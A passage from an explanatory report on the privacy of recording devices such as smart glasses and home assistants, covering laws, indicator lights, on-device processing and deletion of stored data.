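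American lawmakers disagree about whether such devices need their own rules. California's governor vetoed penalties for secretly recording people with smart glasses in places generally considered private, according to LAist's *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (2026). Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, argues for using existing laws against misuse and passing a general federal privacy law. That would avoid a separate law for every gadget, but existing laws help only if people find out they have been recorded.

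### Indicator lights, local processing and deletion

Makers of camera glasses usually fit a small light that turns on during recording. A proposed law in Pennsylvania would require one (Littlechild, 2026, *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light*). Wang and colleagues found that only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers thought the lights were sufficient. Participants said the lights were too small, invisible in bright surroundings, easy to cover and meaningless to people who didn't know about them. Wearers of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses made similar complaints in the videos studied in *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), and one said covering the light did not stop the recording. Of the bystanders in the Chinese survey, 72% wanted a sound as well. A sound would reach people who are facing away, but a companion that recorded all day would have to beep constantly, or people who arrived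 later would not be alerted.

Processing recordings on the device protects people better in principle, because the recordings never reach the company. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026) proposes processing raw audio on the device and keeping the transcripts in encrypted local storage, but does not test such a system. The new Echo devices have chips for running AI models, but that alone doesn't keep recordings off Amazon's servers.

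HomeLoop gives some idea of how much performance would drop with local processing. Gemma 4 31B, which an owner could run at home, reached 69% of GPT-6 Astra's score. ElMallah and colleagues also tried withholding the pictures and giving the models only a list of the people and objects in them, which would keep images out of the cloud. GPT-6 Astra then passed 9 tasks instead of 12, and called emergency services for someone asleep in bed. Better small models should narrow the gap between local and cloud processing. The drop from withholding pictures may be harder to reduce, because a list that omits private details can also omit details the model needs.

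Deletion is the hardest promise for an outsider to check, because a recording that has disappeared from an app may still exist on a server. Companies can also change the settings owners relied on. Ubergizmo (2025) reported that Amazon was phasing out some restrictions on storing voice recordings to make way for Alexa+. Even if a company deletes the audio, its system may keep the facts it has extracted, as the memory in LUDIUS does. Owners can ask the company what it has stored about them, but a visitor who never noticed the device wouldn't know to ask.
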